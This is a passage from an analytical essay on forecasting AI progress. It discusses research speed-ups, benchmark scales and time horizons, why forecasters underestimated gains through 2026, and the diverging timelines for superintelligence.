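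Cotra reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic. For overall capability to improve twice as fast without more compute, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, this requires four to nine times as much research labour, or perhaps ten times as much because ideas get harder to find during the months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The closeness of these figures is encouraging, but Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain, and people's reports of their own productivity are weak evidence.

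Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. This conclusion is also compatible with ideas getting harder to find, as long as AI labour is growing fast enough to outweigh the effect.

### How a change of index bends the line

All of this assumes that measures of capability have a meaningful scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of them does. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same increase in heat, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a tiny improvement or a huge one. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't reliably show how much better. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling require a meaningful scale, so current measures can't support them.

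Time horizons have this problem even though they use ordinary units of time. An AI system can have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. A time horizon that reaches infinity has to grow faster than exponentially at some point, even if the underlying progress is steady.

For example, suppose a model's time horizon is one hour divided by the share of common obstacles that still defeat it. If developers reduce that share by ten percentage points every year, it might fall from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The time horizon would rise from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and its annual growth would increase from 25% to 100%. A plot of time horizons would therefore curve sharply upward, even though developers removed the same number of obstacles each year.

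The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its test in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The longer trend, which includes earlier models, hardly changed.

Checking several measures reduces the risk of being misled by one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checked four and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For each of these three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

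Several curves fitted individual measures about as well as two straight lines did, and the choice between them matters for forecasts. Two straight lines suggest that progress sped up once, when a new method arrived, and will now continue at its new pace, whereas a curve suggests that it will keep speeding up. An intelligence explosion would eventually produce a curve, but its early stages could look much like the second straight line.

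### Why most forecasts were too low

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, whereas the depletion of ideas might lead one to expect them to overestimate it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

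Some of Todd's own forecasts were among the misses, although Todd was more bullish than most:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
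| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A forecaster could make such errors by expecting ideas to run out too quickly or effort to grow too slowly. Todd attributes the early misses partly to something like the first error. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to its old pace, so Todd often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. Expecting a burst of progress to fade is reasonable if the burst comes from a small deposit of easy ideas.

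Forecasters also underestimated how much money would be available for research. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. To the extent that companies spent the extra money on research, a forecaster who underestimated revenue would have predicted too little progress even with the right value of r.

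But faster growth in effort can explain only part of the error. Suppose forecasters expected effort to keep growing 2.4-fold a year, but it grew fourfold a year for 18 months. With r at 1.07 and no duplication, efficiency would end up about five months ahead of the forecast. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so a score of 94% in September 2026 came more than three years early.

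Part of the rest comes from misreading the scale. Todd admits missing that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A low score that has just doubled is therefore a sign of much larger gains to come. The clearest failure, which no adjustment to r would have corrected, concerned what AI could do at all. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

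Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far, and that Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

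A forecast can also look worse after two months than after ten. Cotra's median prediction for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. By February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Cotra concluded that the forecast was too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original median. This may be luck, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it shows how misleading a single jump can be.

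### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Cotra now thinks a much faster outcome is possible. If the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads METR's figures the same way and puts them several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Two weeks before METR's report on Anthropic, Todd cited an estimate that events had moved at 70–90% of that scenario's speed.

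Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it improved so quickly at mathematics.

Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In his November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

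These forecasts concern different milestones, so the gaps between their dates somewhat overstate the disagreement. The remaining disagreement depends heavily on questions that past growth rates can't settle, including how far AI labour can speed up research without a matching increase in chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI labour can't do this at all, and AI can complete month-long tasks in 2033 if OpenAI's spending slows as projected. Cotra's extrapolation requires AI's contribution to keep rising for at least several more months.

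The other question is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of this. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. If choosing research directions is more like these tasks than like mathematics, AI time horizons could keep growing quickly while people still limit the pace of research.

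### A new paradigm, a stall and a full benchmark

A new paradigm can make a forecast too low by opening up ideas that earlier researchers couldn't reach, as reasoning models did. A forecaster in 2023 who knew r and correctly predicted every laboratory's budget would still have missed the jump that reasoning models brought.

Averages don't help much in forecasting rare, large discoveries. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of a discovery equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, about the size of the gain from reasoning on some benchmarks. This adds an average of 0.46 log points a year, half of Tadepalli's 0.92 for ordinary efficiency growth. But most years would bring no such discovery, and a year that did would gain two and a half years of ordinary progress at once. A forecaster should therefore give a wide range that extends further towards fast progress. Past efficiency growth already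 includes some discoveries of this kind, so adding the full average to it would count them twice.

If spending stalled, a forecast would be too high, and the trend line would give little early warning. In the worked example, efficiency still doubled in the first year after effort slowed. A smaller budget for training runs would show up sooner, but laboratories could hide it for a while by releasing models they had already trained. Hiring, chip orders and revenue are better warning signs than benchmark scores. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total revenue growth now depends heavily on whether Anthropic can keep its pace.

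In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold annual growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It expected this because laboratories had been putting a rapidly growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and that share couldn't keep growing as fast once it was large. The argument is sound, but by November that year time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

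When a benchmark is nearly saturated, scores can rise more slowly even if new ideas are no harder to find. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 23. Multiplying the odds by the same factor again would raise the score only to 99.7%. Someone looking only at the scores would see a gain of 54 percentage points followed by one of less than 6, and might conclude that the easy ideas had run out.

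METR has had to keep adding longer tasks for this reason. In January, its revised test already had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, so the top of the scale depends on a handful of results. Tests that are too hard cause the opposite problem. If models design evaluations and METR's staff judge them all useless, the score stays at zero while the models improve, and the first useful evaluation will look like a sudden breakthrough.
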